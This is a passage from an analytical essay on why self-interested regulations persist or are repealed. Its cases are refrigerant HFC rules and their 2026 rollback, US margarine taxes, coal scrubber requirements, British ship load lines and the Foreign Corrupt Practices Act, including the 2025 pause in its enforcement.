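This supports the view that rules are weaker when those who must comply gain nothing. American growers were still using thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide years after the deadline, whereas DuPont had asked the EPA to bring its own deadline forward. But the growers won only a delay. They had to justify their exemptions repeatedly to the other members of a treaty that already had broad support, and the table shows the permitted amount shrinking each time. Without such a treaty, a rule that offered growers no profit might not have survived their opposition.

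### From CFCs to HFCs

DuPont's main hope for replacing CFCs in 1988 was 134a, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC). HFCs contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. They also became a cheap commodity, as CFCs had before them. By 2017 the United States was charging anti-dumping duties on several HFC products from China. DuPont had by then spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours, which competed with Honeywell to sell patented replacements for HFCs. American producers again had a more expensive product whose sales would grow if governments restricted the older one.

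In October 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. Congress acted before the United States joined this Kigali Amendment. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which President Trump signed in December 2020, cuts US production and consumption of HFCs by about 85 per cent by 2036, according to the California Attorney General's summary. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, writes that the law won unusual bipartisan support because manufacturers of alternative coolants were scattered across the country.

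The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from both industry and environmental groups. The amendment will restrict trade in HFCs with non-members from 2033, and supporters warned that American manufacturers would lose export markets to Chinese competitors if the country stayed out. Opponents objected that the treaty gave China later deadlines by classing it as a developing country. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to attach a declaration that China is not a developing country, but this did not change China's deadlines. Rivalry with China may help to explain the ratification, but it is weaker evidence of why Congress restricted HFCs, because the AIM Act already required the domestic cuts.

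### The rollback of 2026

Under the AIM Act, the EPA must reduce the total supply of HFCs, manages the gases already in use, and may restrict them in particular kinds of equipment. The agency has much more freedom over the equipment restrictions, and in 2023, under President Biden, it applied them to more than 40 categories of product. Most of the restrictions set a maximum global warming potential, which compares a gas's warming effect with that of the same weight of carbon dioxide.

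The second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2023 rule, and proposed changes in October. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), published in May, set out the final version:

| Equipment | Under the 2023 rule | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket cooling systems | Limit of 150 or 300 | Limit of 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Cold-storage warehouses | Limit of 150 or 300 | Limit of 700 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
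| Small cooling units for making computer chips | Limits from 2026 or 2028 | Limits from 2030 |
| Home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | Installation deadline, already extended to January 2026 | No installation deadline |

The EPA's main argument was the cost of living. It described the AIM Act as "inherently inflationary" and expected supermarkets to pass on almost all their savings to shoppers. It estimated that equipment owners would save $976 million up to 2050, or $56 million a year, which is less than 20 cents a year for each American. The agency listed the costs to manufacturers but did not quantify them. It did estimate an extra 68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in emissions by 2050, according to SEJ's *EPA Rollbacks Could Raise AC, Refrigeration Costs, Not Promised Savings* (2026).

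Many manufacturers were furious. HillPhoenix, which makes supermarket refrigerators that use carbon dioxide as the coolant, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready for the original deadlines. Lennox International told the EPA that a delay would lead to cancelled orders and leave it with millions of dollars of unwanted materials. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, told Chemnick that foreign manufacturers could now go on selling their old equipment in the United States while "you're punishing those companies that did invest". DuPont helped to found the Alliance, under a different name, in 1980 to fight the EPA over CFCs.

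The Alliance and another manufacturers' association sued the EPA in June. *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* (Cheuk, 2026) reports that in August they asked the court to speed up the case because the delay was imposing "nonrecoverable" costs on companies that had already invested. As Coate and Morris would predict, companies that have already spent money on meeting the rule are among its most determined defenders. They also have allies who want the rule for environmental reasons. NRDC, a large environmental group, brought its own case and described it as "aligned with the industries" that make cooling products. According to SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), 18 states, Washington, D.C. and New York City also sued.

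Yet the companies' investments did not stop the EPA from delaying the deadlines. The agency acknowledged that businesses had relied on the old ones, but argued that the law required it only to consider that reliance among other factors. Industry was also divided. Several industry groups had challenged the 2023 rule as too strict, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule*. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *States, Cities Sue EPA Over Refrigerant Relief* (2026) defends the delay, arguing that businesses need flexibility over when to replace expensive equipment. McKenna's *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, is suing because it thinks the rollback did not go far enough.

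The division depends on who pays. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so their users had little reason to fight the phase-out of the 1980s. A supermarket buying a whole new cooling system faces a larger cost, and grocers are an organised industry themselves. A rule can therefore lose support while it is still profitable for the companies that wanted it, if its costs fall on another powerful group.

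Even the rule's supporters defend only the parts that suit them. Bloomberg Law's *Cooling and Heating Groups Sue EPA for 'Overreach' in HFC Rule* (2021) reported that HARDI, an equipment distributors' association that had supported the AIM Act, sued the EPA for going too far in carrying out the act. In 2026 HARDI sued again, this time because the agency had relaxed the limits for supermarkets and warehouses. ACCA, an air-conditioning contractors' association that joined the suit, welcomed the end of the installation deadline for older home air conditioners, which could have left its members and their suppliers with stock they could not use.

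Most of the American system survives for now. The strict limits for supermarkets and warehouses are due to return in 2032, and the 2026 changes did not affect most other product categories. In June, Kurt (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* that the Supreme Court had left in place a ruling upholding the EPA's implementation of the AIM Act. Federal rules on refrigerant leaks have expanded to smaller systems, according to Dykstra (2026) in *Leak Rules Tighten as Threshold Drops to 15 Pounds*. However, the EPA has proposed exempting refrigerated transport from those rules and may reconsider them more broadly, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In the European Union, companies placed 2 per cent less HFC on the market in 2025 than the law allowed, according to Everitt (2026) in *European HFC phase-out remains on track*.

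The most secure part of the American law is the shrinking limit on the total supply of HFCs, because Congress wrote it into the statute and the EPA cannot simply drop it. The looser equipment limits now allow demand to stay high while that supply falls. ACCA and its allies cite the EPA's own projection that refrigerant prices will be 12 to 24 per cent higher by 2029 as a result. Higher prices could push supermarkets towards the newer coolants without any equipment rule, but they could also lead grocers to ask Congress to raise the supply limit.

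## What happens when the protected industry loses ground?

DuPont and its successors kept finding new products to sell as the rules on refrigerants tightened. American dairy farmers and the owners of high-sulphur coal mines had nothing similar to switch to. Each group won a rule that handicapped a rival product. Congress eventually repealed both rules but kept pursuing their stated aims. A government can keep a rule's aim of reducing some harm while dropping its protectionist method, the part that steers business towards the rule's backers.

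### Margarine

A French chemist patented margarine in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter. American meatpackers made it from the fat of slaughtered cattle, and in the 1870s it cost less than half as much as butter, according to AIER, a free-market research institute. American Heritage's *Time Machine* quotes the dairy industry calling margarine "a compound of diseased hogs and dead dogs". The industry had a stronger argument about fraud, because grocers sold butter from open containers and a dishonest one could easily substitute margarine.

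In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and imposed licence fees. The health argument did not fit this law very well. Joseph Brown, a senator from Georgia, told colleagues that taxing margarine instead of banning it amounted to admitting that it was wholesome, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*.

The dispute then moved to colour. By 1898, 32 of the 45 states restricted the colouring of margarine, the Science History Institute reports. Some states required manufacturers to dye it pink, until the Supreme Court struck down these "pink laws" in 1898. In 1902 Congress raised the federal tax to ten cents a pound on margarine coloured to look like butter, and cut it to a quarter of a cent on white margarine. A version of the bill in the Congressional Record (1901) also gave states no permission to forbid plain margarine that sellers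 honestly identified.

This was partly a law against fraud. But according to National Geographic, butter makers dyed their own product too, because butter from corn-fed cows is pale. A clear label would also have told shoppers what they were buying. *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 1999) attributes the margarine laws of the United States and Canada to pressure from interest groups. According to AIER's account of this research, mislabelling was a real problem, but dairy producers wanted more than labels. Manufacturers got round the higher tax by selling white margarine with a capsule of yellow dye, which customers mixed in at home.

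Consumers bore most of the cost of these laws, but each lost too little to organise, as Olson's theory predicts. Livestock owners and cottonseed-oil makers, who sold fats to the margarine factories, did object to the 1902 bill. The congressional committee in charge decided the bill would not greatly hurt either group.

The next generation of cotton growers was harder to dismiss because margarine had become an important market for southern cotton. During the 1930s and 1940s, margarine manufacturers switched largely to vegetable oils from American farms. Time reported from the tenth annual convention of the National Cotton Council that margarine was worth $80 million a year to planters, who thought they could easily sell twice as much cottonseed oil if Congress repealed the tax.

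Soybeans did more to break up the coalition, because farmers grew them in the same Midwestern states that produced butter. Historians at the U.S. House of Representatives write that Midwestern delegations, now representing both dairy and soybean producers, no longer opposed margarine as a bloc. A vote for the tax had once pleased farmers at the expense of shoppers, but now it set dairy farmers against soybean farmers.

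The Senate Finance Committee's *Oleomargarine Tax Repeal* (1948) records hearings on a bill that, judging by its title, would only have repealed the tax on margarine. The committee's *Oleo Tax Repeal* (1949) covers a bill that was also meant to regulate margarine. By then Walter George of Georgia, a cotton state, chaired the committee. President Truman signed the repeal in March 1950. According to Time's *Butter Fingers*, Congress replaced the tax with rules that shops sell margarine in conspicuously marked wrappers and that restaurants serving yellow margarine identify it clearly or cut it into triangles.

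Sixteen states still prohibited yellow margarine at that point, and six had special taxes. They dropped these laws one at a time. Minnesota legislators had tightened the state's restrictions in 1933 and again in 1945, according to MNopedia, but the state Farm Bureau eventually supported repeal on behalf of its soybean growers. A delegate complained in 1962 that many people were driving to Iowa for coloured margarine, according to The Columbian's *Why Minn. once required margarine to be pink*. Wisconsin, one of the strongest dairy states, held out until 1967, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Government Came to Decide the Color of Your Food*. Quebec still prohibited the yellow colouring when Dupré wrote in 1999.

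The switch to American oils was gradual, so we can only say that the federal tax lasted between five and twenty years after its political support began to weaken. Wisconsin's ban lasted another 17 years. The dairy farmers wanted the tax as much as ever. Margarine output had grown by 542 million pounds a year during the butter shortages of the Second World War, while butter output fell by a similar amount, and in 1950 butter prices were slipping and surpluses were growing. The dairy farmers lost to other farmers who now had a good reason to oppose the tax. Because the original motive for the tax had not faded, its repeal is little evidence of whether a rule can survive without its founding motive.

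Protection also did not shrink in step with the industry, although the declining-industry model predicts that it would. The federal tax on coloured margarine stayed at ten cents from 1902 to 1950, then ended all at once. Consumer prices nearly tripled over that period, though, so inflation had already made the tax a much lighter burden by the end.

Repealing the tax does not seem to have increased any of the dangers that Congress had debated. The tax had never set a standard for margarine's ingredients, and the new labelling rules dealt with fraud more directly. By the 1950s, margarine had a reputation as the healthier spread because it contained less saturated fat. Scientists later found that the trans fats in many hardened margarines raise the risk of heart disease. The tax may have accidentally prevented some harm by discouraging people from eating margarine, but nobody in 1950 was defending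 it on those grounds.

A related law, the Filled Milk Act of 1923, lasted almost as long without any such split among farmers. It banned interstate shipments of skimmed milk in which manufacturers had replaced the butterfat with vegetable oil. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in the 1938 case *Carolene Products*, but a lower federal court struck it down in 1972. Miller (1997) observes in *The True Story of Carolene Products* that supermarkets now sell filled milk openly.

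### How a pollution rule protected dirty coal

Coal-fired power plants release sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 the EPA limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of it per million British thermal units of heat. A plant could meet this limit by installing a scrubber or by burning low-sulphur coal, much of which came from the West. Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana began to import western coal, and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal started to lose customers.

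The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to also set a percentage reduction in emissions, measured against what a plant would emit if it burned the same coal untreated. The EPA's 1979 rule kept the 1.2-pound ceiling and required plants to remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, or at least 70 per cent if their final emissions were below 0.6 pounds. When the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), it noted that nobody disputed that every new coal plant would need a scrubber, even if its coal was clean enough to meet the ceiling without one.

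A numerical example shows why this helped the eastern mines. The sulphur figures below come from Smith and Randle's *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, which also reports that low-sulphur coal typically cost about 20 per cent more. The prices are invented. Suppose a utility in Illinois is planning a new plant, and scrubbing adds 60 cents per MBtu to the cost of local coal and 40 cents to the cost of western coal.

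| | Local high-sulphur coal | Western low-sulphur coal |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide without a scrubber (lb per MBtu) | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Price of the coal (per MBtu) | $1.50 | $1.80 |
| Removal required by the 1971 rule | 82% | None |
| Total cost under the 1971 rule | $2.10 | $1.80 |
| Removal required by the 1979 rule | 90% | 70% |
| Sulphur dioxide under the 1979 rule (lb per MBtu) | 0.66 | 0.24 |
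| Total cost under the 1979 rule | $2.10 | $2.20 |

Under the 1971 rule, the utility saves 30 cents by buying western coal, because it avoids the scrubber. The 1979 rule removes that saving by requiring a scrubber whichever coal the utility burns, so the cheaper local coal becomes the better choice. The utility's emissions fall from 0.8 pounds to 0.66, and its costs rise by a sixth.

The EPA had also considered a ceiling of 0.55 pounds. If this had been the only requirement, the plant could have met it by removing 31 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from western coal or 92 per cent from local coal. The air would have been slightly cleaner than under the 1979 rule, and western coal would have kept much of its advantage.

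### Ackerman and Hassler's account

The best-known history of the rule is *Clean coal/dirty air*, by the Yale legal scholars Ackerman and Hassler (1981), whose subtitle calls the Clean Air Act "a multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers". According to the Cato Institute's summary of their argument, *The Clean Air Act*, Congress had to decide whether to make scrubbing compulsory and whether to lower the emissions ceiling. Environmentalists wanted both, but the utilities and the eastern coal industry together made that impossible. Neither environmentalists nor eastern coal producers wanted to leave the law as it was. The realistic choice was between compulsory scrubbing with the old ceiling and a lower ceiling that utilities could meet however they liked.

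The second option threatened the eastern mines, so the United Mine Workers lobbied for scrubbing alongside the National Clean Air Coalition. Environmentalists had come to see the scrubber as a simple, reliable technology that would also keep the air clean in unpolluted parts of the West. Some also adopted the coal producers' arguments. A Sierra Club spokesman lamented that eastern high-sulphur coal was "having a hard time getting a market".

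The official record supports much of this account. Congress inserted language favouring locally available coal into the 1977 law. Another part of the law, section 125, protected local coal so openly that a Kentucky mining company challenged it as unconstitutional. Judge Hermansdorfer (1979) upheld it, ruling that Congress may protect some local industries at the expense of others. When the EPA explained its 1979 rule, it said the 1.2-pound ceiling would encourage the use of local high-sulphur coal. The agency had settled on that ceiling after two meetings with Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader from the coal state of West Virginia. The National Coal Association also attended both meetings. The Environmental Defense Fund sued over these and other late contacts, but the D.C. Circuit found them lawful.

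There was also a public-interest argument for making new plants burn dirty coal. Low-sulphur coal was in limited supply, and old plants needed it more because adding a scrubber to an existing plant is harder than building one into a new plant. The parties to the court case agreed that Congress had wanted to reserve low-sulphur coal for old plants. A politician could believe this argument and also welcome the rule's effect on mining jobs in West Virginia, so it is hard to judge how much each motive mattered. The percentage requirement probably still counts as a self-interested rule, because environmentalists had little chance of getting compulsory scrubbing through Congress without the coal industry's help.

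Ackerman and Hassler also claimed that the rule would cost tens of billions of dollars and leave the air in some populous areas worse than before. Smith, who worked at the EPA, and Randle, who had recently left it, replied in a private capacity that this criticism was aimed at the wrong rule. The EPA had proposed nearly uniform scrubbing in 1978 but adopted the more flexible version with the 70 per cent minimum in 1979. This let utilities use dry scrubbing, a newer and cheaper process, on low-sulphur coal. The EPA's projections for 1995 showed emissions 14 per cent lower nationally than under the 1971 rule, and lower in every region. The lower ceiling that Ackerman and Hassler preferred would have cost about the same, and the difference in emissions was smaller than the model's margin of error.

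This reply weakens the claim that the rule made pollution worse, but not decisively, because the projected improvement in the Midwest was only 3 per cent and depended on dry scrubbing being as cheap as the EPA expected. Smith and Randle concede that emissions there would have risen slightly if dry scrubbing had cost as much as the older process. They say little against the article's history of the coalition, and they praise its criticism of how Congress and the EPA make decisions.

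Smith and Randle also offer an argument for scrubbers that Ackerman and Hassler undervalued. A utility that relies on clean coal can save money by secretly burning dirtier coal, but a utility with a scrubber has already paid most of the scrubber's cost and saves little by switching it off. Their sources said that utilities with scrubbers tried hard to comply and did not try to weaken the standard. This resembles the effect Coate and Morris describe, in which past spending reduces the desire for repeal, although the evidence comes only from interviews with one consultant and one government lawyer.

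### The change in 1990

Two developments made the rule less valuable to eastern coal producers during the 1980s. Congress deregulated the freight railways in 1980, and hauling western coal to the Midwest became much cheaper. Utilities also built far fewer coal plants than the roughly 350 the EPA had expected by 1995. Because the percentage requirement applied only to new plants, it protected a much smaller market than the coal industry had hoped. Eastern producers still wanted protection from western coal, and probably needed it more than before.

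Meanwhile, acid rain had become a national controversy, and the coalition's two halves wanted opposite responses. Most of the sulphur came from old plants, which the percentage requirement did not cover. NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw* describes research by Revesz and Lienke, who argue that lenient treatment of old plants kept them running decades longer than legislators had expected and caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. Environmentalists wanted deep cuts in these plants' emissions. High-sulphur mining interests feared such cuts because many old plants could make them most easily by switching to lower-sulphur coal.

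Congress required the cuts in November 1990. The law, reproduced in the EPA's *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control* (2015), aims to reduce annual sulphur dioxide emissions by ten million tons from their 1980 level. From 2000 it generally limits power plants to 8.9 million allowances a year, each permitting one ton of emissions. That is less than half of the 18.6 million tons they emitted in 1975. The EPA gives most allowances free to existing plants, whose owners may use, save or sell them.

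Allowance trading made it unnecessary to prescribe how plants cut their emissions. On Smith and Randle's figures, in 1980 dollars, scrubbing cost about $333 per ton of sulphur dioxide at a plant burning typical Midwestern coal and about $2,000 at one burning western coal. A percentage requirement makes both plants scrub. If they can trade, the first plant can remove an extra ton and sell its spare allowance to the second for, say, $1,000. Total emissions stay the same, the first plant makes a $667 profit, and the second saves $1,000. Other plants may find it cheaper to switch to low-sulphur coal, and the EPA's *Overview* of the 1990 amendments lists promoting such coal among the law's purposes. The high-sulphur mines received some compensation. Plants that installed a scrubber removing 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide could qualify for a later deadline, and the House added a $250 million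 programme to help displaced workers.

A section of the same law, titled "Repeal of percent reduction", removed the percentage requirement 13 years after Congress adopted it and roughly ten years after cheaper rail freight began to undermine its purpose. By then, the coalition's environmentalists had a better way to cut pollution, and the coal industry could not defend the old method alone.

The repeal changed less for new plants than its title suggests. Congress ordered the EPA to write new standards that would not let any plant emit more than the old ones had. In the example above, a new plant burning western coal would still have to cut its emissions to 0.24 pounds per MBtu, which it could hardly do without a scrubber. The EPA was also slow to rewrite its rule, and the old percentages still applied to plants begun as late as February 2005. Utilities gained most of their new freedom at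 the old plants, where they burned most of their coal.

Pollution did not increase as a result, and total emissions from power plants had fallen below the cap by the late 2000s. Moore, in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, complained that Congress had repealed "fundamental and successful provisions". Repeal without the cap and the limit on new plants could have done harm, because a new plant burning western coal could then have emitted more than three times as much sulphur dioxide. Congress guarded against this by making the repeal apply only as long as new plants must hold allowances for their emissions. If a later Congress abolished that requirement, the old percentage requirement would return.

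## Does imposing the rule on foreign competitors make it last?

The margarine tax and the scrubber requirement protected some American producers from others. Many safety rules instead bind a country's own firms but not their foreign competitors. The firms complain that they are losing business to rivals who don't have to comply. Their government can then relax the rule or extend it to the rivals, which we call levelling. A firm that cannot escape a rule has good reason to want its competitors to face it too, even if it fought the rule at first.

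Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, so in 1987 the US government issued rules requiring many trawlers to fit their nets with an escape hatch for turtles. Shrimpers complained that the hatches also let shrimp out, and in 1989 some of them blockaded ports on the Gulf of Mexico. That November, Congress kept the requirement and barred shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles to a comparable standard.

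DeSombre's *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (1995) examined 13 American laws that threatened import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. She concluded that the laws were not simply protectionist. American firms already faced a conservation rule that put them at a disadvantage, and environmentalists wanted the same rule to apply abroad. Her later book found no case in which industry or environmentalists managed to push a rule abroad without engaging the other group's interests.

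Whether foreign companies accept a government's rule depends partly on the size of its market, as the political scientist David Vogel emphasised in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because they could not afford to stop selling there. Vogel called this the "California effect". If complying costs $10 million a year, an exporter that earns $50 million a year in the market will comply, but one that earns $5 million will leave. Exporters that have paid to comply may then want the same rule at home, where it burdens competitors who don't export. German carmakers that already met American limits supported stricter European ones for this reason.

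DeSombre's book adds that the threat to close the market must be credible, which is more likely when industry and environmentalists both want the government to carry it out. The ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members worked in a similar way. Imposing a rule on foreign competitors should be harder when officials cannot check compliance at the border. For example, customs officers can test a car's exhaust, but they cannot check how a foreign company won a contract in a third country.

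### The load line

A load line is a mark on a ship's side that shows how deeply its crew may load it. More freeboard, the height of the deck above the water, makes a ship safer in rough seas but leaves less room for paying cargo. A ship that carries 5,200 tons instead of 5,000 earns 4 per cent more freight income with almost the same crew and fuel.

The British campaign for load lines in the 1870s was largely humanitarian. Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, accused shipowners of sending sailors to sea in overloaded, heavily insured ships, and his book *Our Seamen* (1873) caused a public outcry. Many shipowners opposed him. In 1876 Parliament required a load line but let each owner decide where to paint it, which made the mark nearly useless. According to an article in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, a committee drew up standard freeboard tables in 1885, adapting earlier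 ones from the ship-survey society Lloyd's Register, and the tables became law in 1890. Some careful owners may have been glad to see reckless competitors restrained, but most of the pressure came from the public and the sailors.

The competitive motive came later. British law already applied to some foreign ships in British ports. The *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* (Irish Statute Book) let the government exempt ships from countries whose own loading rules were "equally effective". The *Merchant Shipping Act 1906* extended the main British load-line rules to all foreign ships while they were in British ports.

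Members of Parliament argued about this openly in terms of competition. In *Merchant Shipping Bill*, a debate recorded in Hansard, one member wanted to "put both British and foreign ships really upon an equality". He complained about an exemption for foreign ships that called only to refuel with coal. Under it, officials could not act against an overloaded foreign ship even when it was tied up beside a British one carrying hundreds of tons less. The government's proposals also dealt with foreign sailors, and in Hansard's *Merchant Shipping Acts Amendment (No. 2)*, members argued over whether sailors from British India counted as foreign competition. These debates suggest that the extension of 1906, unlike the original load line, owed a lot to commercial interests. They don't prove that safety was a pretext, since overloading a foreign ship endangered its crew too.

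The government also relaxed the rule for British ships that year. In March, David Lloyd George, the minister responsible for shipping, confirmed that his department had approved changes to the freeboard tables (Hansard 1906). A member asked whether he had consulted representatives of the seamen. Lloyd George said he had consulted the bodies that surveyed ships and assigned their load lines, but no other associations.

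Critics later blamed the new tables for an increase in shipwrecks. According to another article in Maritime History of the Great Lakes, a load line committee rejected the charge, finding that insufficient freeboard had nothing to do with two losses that courts had investigated. The committee also found that the revised tables were safe, although some ships took more water on deck and became less comfortable. This is fairly reassuring, but two wrecks and a set of damage records could not rule out a small increase in danger.

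Lloyd George had therefore narrowed the gap between British and foreign ships by letting British ships load more and making foreign ships load less. A government that extends a rule to foreign competitors may also have to loosen it, because foreign firms and governments will find a looser rule easier to accept.

Treaties then replaced the British rule. In 1930 the main shipping nations agreed in London on a convention that set common load lines. Parliament repealed the relevant section of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1906* when it put the convention into law. A second convention, in 1966, updated the tables for newer and larger ships and let some of them load more deeply, partly because steel hatch covers kept water out better than wooden ones. The 1966 convention is still in force, and its members now register nearly all the world's merchant tonnage. Under a 1988 protocol, port officials must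 give ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than they give members' ships.

The load line has outlasted the motive for the 1906 extension. British owners had more than a third of the world's merchant tonnage then, and British-registered ships now make up a tiny share of it. Applying the rule to foreign ships probably helped it survive, because every country that obeys the limits now has the same reason Britain had to insist that others do too. But this isn't the only reason it survived, since insurers also want ships to stay afloat and the humanitarian case for the load line is as good as it was in the 1870s.

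### The ban on foreign bribery

In the mid-1970s, investigations that grew out of the Watergate scandal uncovered secret payments by American companies to politicians abroad. More than 400 companies admitted to questionable payments totaling over $300 million. The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid officials in Japan, Italy and the Netherlands. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977. The act forbids companies to pay foreign officials to win or keep business and requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to keep accurate accounts.

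Congress wanted to restore trust in American business and avoid further embarrassment with allies. The rule was not self-interested, because the companies it bound did not expect to profit from it. They had a plausible complaint, since other countries did not forbid their companies to bribe foreign officials, and France and Germany often let companies deduct such bribes on their taxes.

The government brought few cases in the following decade, and Congress debated repeal. In 1988 Congress instead relaxed the law and tried to bind foreign competitors to similar rules, much as Lloyd George had. It narrowed the law, in part by exempting small payments that speed up routine services such as issuing a permit. It also instructed the president to seek an agreement with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies.

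The negotiations took nine years. The United States still "stood alone" when OECD members signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, according to Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25*. Each member promised to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Corruption scandals in several European countries had made the old practice awkward to defend. In 1998, Congress extended the American law to foreign companies and people who further a bribe while on American territory.

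The United States also had a large market to use as leverage, in this case its capital market. Foreign companies that list their shares in New York must obey the FCPA. In 2008, the German engineering company Siemens paid American authorities $800 million to settle bribery charges, more than any American company had paid under the law by then.

Dozens of countries have adopted the ban, but many hardly enforce it. According to OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026), the convention's 46 members had convicted or punished at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings by the end of 2024. Sixteen members had never reported a penalty. The number of people newly punished in criminal cases fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards. China and India, two of the largest exporters outside the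 OECD, have not joined.

### The pause of 2025

Donald Trump called the FCPA a "horrible law" in 2012 because it put American businesses at a disadvantage, but his first administration enforced it vigorously. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) counts 164 enforcement actions from 2017 to 2020, or 41 a year, compared with 24 a year under President Biden. Bribery investigations take years, so each president inherits many cases from the last.

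On 10 February 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and review its open cases. The White House argued that the law stopped American companies from doing what was common among their competitors, "creating an uneven playing field". The order also linked national security to American companies' ability to win "strategic business advantages" in critical minerals and deep-water ports, according to Mondaq's *What the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Criminal Enforcement Pause Means for Companies*. As he signed the order, Trump told reporters that the law had made it very hard to make deals, according to IBA Global Insight's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*.

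The pause ended on 9 June with new guidelines for prosecutors. Prosecutors are now to consider whether a bribe is connected to a drug cartel or another international criminal organisation, whether it hurt an identifiable American competitor that acted honestly, whether it threatens national security, and whether there are strong signs that particular people acted corruptly. A senior official summed up the aim as "the vindication of U.S. interests". No single factor is decisive, so prosecutors can still pursue American companies.

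The US agencies that enforce the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) now have far fewer cases. The Justice Department ended about half of its open investigations, according to Just Security's *A Year Later* (2026). It brought seven actions in 2025, only two of them against companies, which WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) describes as the lowest level since the law firm began counting in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law against listed companies, brought none that year. The last year it had brought none was 1999, according to Jaclyn Jaeger in the trade publication Compliance Week. The SEC had brought no new cases in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

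Competitiveness does not explain all of this, because some of the beneficiaries were foreign. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) reports that the Justice Department ended two arrangements with Swiss companies early: its agreement with ABB and the outside monitoring of Glencore. In May 2026 the department asked a court to drop charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over an alleged bribery scheme worth $265 million. When the judge ordered it to justify the request, the department replied that India was better placed to deal with the matter, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026).

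But enforcement has continued. TIGO Guatemala, a telephone company, agreed in November 2025 to pay $118 million in a case that prosecutors tied to drug money. The Scoular Company, a Nebraska agricultural business, settled bribery charges in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that the last defendant in a case dating from 2013, a former sales manager at an aircraft-maintenance company, pleaded guilty that month. In November the Justice Department brought its first case under a 2023 law that bars foreign officials from demanding bribes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026).

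Congress has not repealed the FCPA, but the Justice Department now enforces it much less and the SEC hardly at all. It is too early to say whether this decline will last. The Justice Department advertised for new foreign-bribery prosecutors in June 2026, but three more of its current ones announced that month that they were leaving.

### Did the treaty preserve the rule?

In the United States, the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention seems to have made little difference. Article 5 forbids "considerations of national economic interest" from influencing the investigation and prosecution of foreign bribery, but Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on almost exactly those grounds. The pause doesn't show whether the convention could have prevented repeal, because only Congress could have repealed the act and Trump's order did not ask it to.

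The convention's members evaluate one another through a Working Group on Bribery, which publishes its findings, and the country under review cannot veto them. The convention has no court and no fines. A month after the order, the United States explained the pause to the group at a meeting the Justice Department did not attend. Other members "expressed concerns" and asked the United States to report again in June, according to the OECD Working Group on Bribery's *Public Summary Record* (2025).

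The Working Group's criticism has been more effective in the past. In 2006 Britain, citing national security, dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the British company BAE Systems. The group criticised Britain repeatedly, and Parliament passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010. But American prosecutors had also pursued BAE, which paid the United States $400 million that year. The threat of American prosecution gave other governments a reason to deal with their own companies first. No other member has yet shown that it can put the same pressure on the United States.

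Britain, France and Switzerland have tried to fill some of the gap with a joint prosecutors' task force, announced in March 2025. It has produced no joint cases and gives its members no shared jurisdiction, according to the International Bar Association's *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle*. Their work outside the task force is more encouraging. France settled a case late in 2025 in coordination with Estonia and Ukraine. In May 2026 Britain reached its first corporate foreign-bribery settlement in five years, under which Ultra Electronics will pay £14.8 million in fines and costs.

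Other governments are strengthening their laws. The European Union adopted common definitions and minimum penalties for corruption in April 2026, and a German bill would raise the maximum fine for a company whose manager intentionally commits an offence from €10 million to €40 million. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand applied to join the convention in 2025. Fewer countries would have applied if everyone had expected the convention to collapse without the United States.

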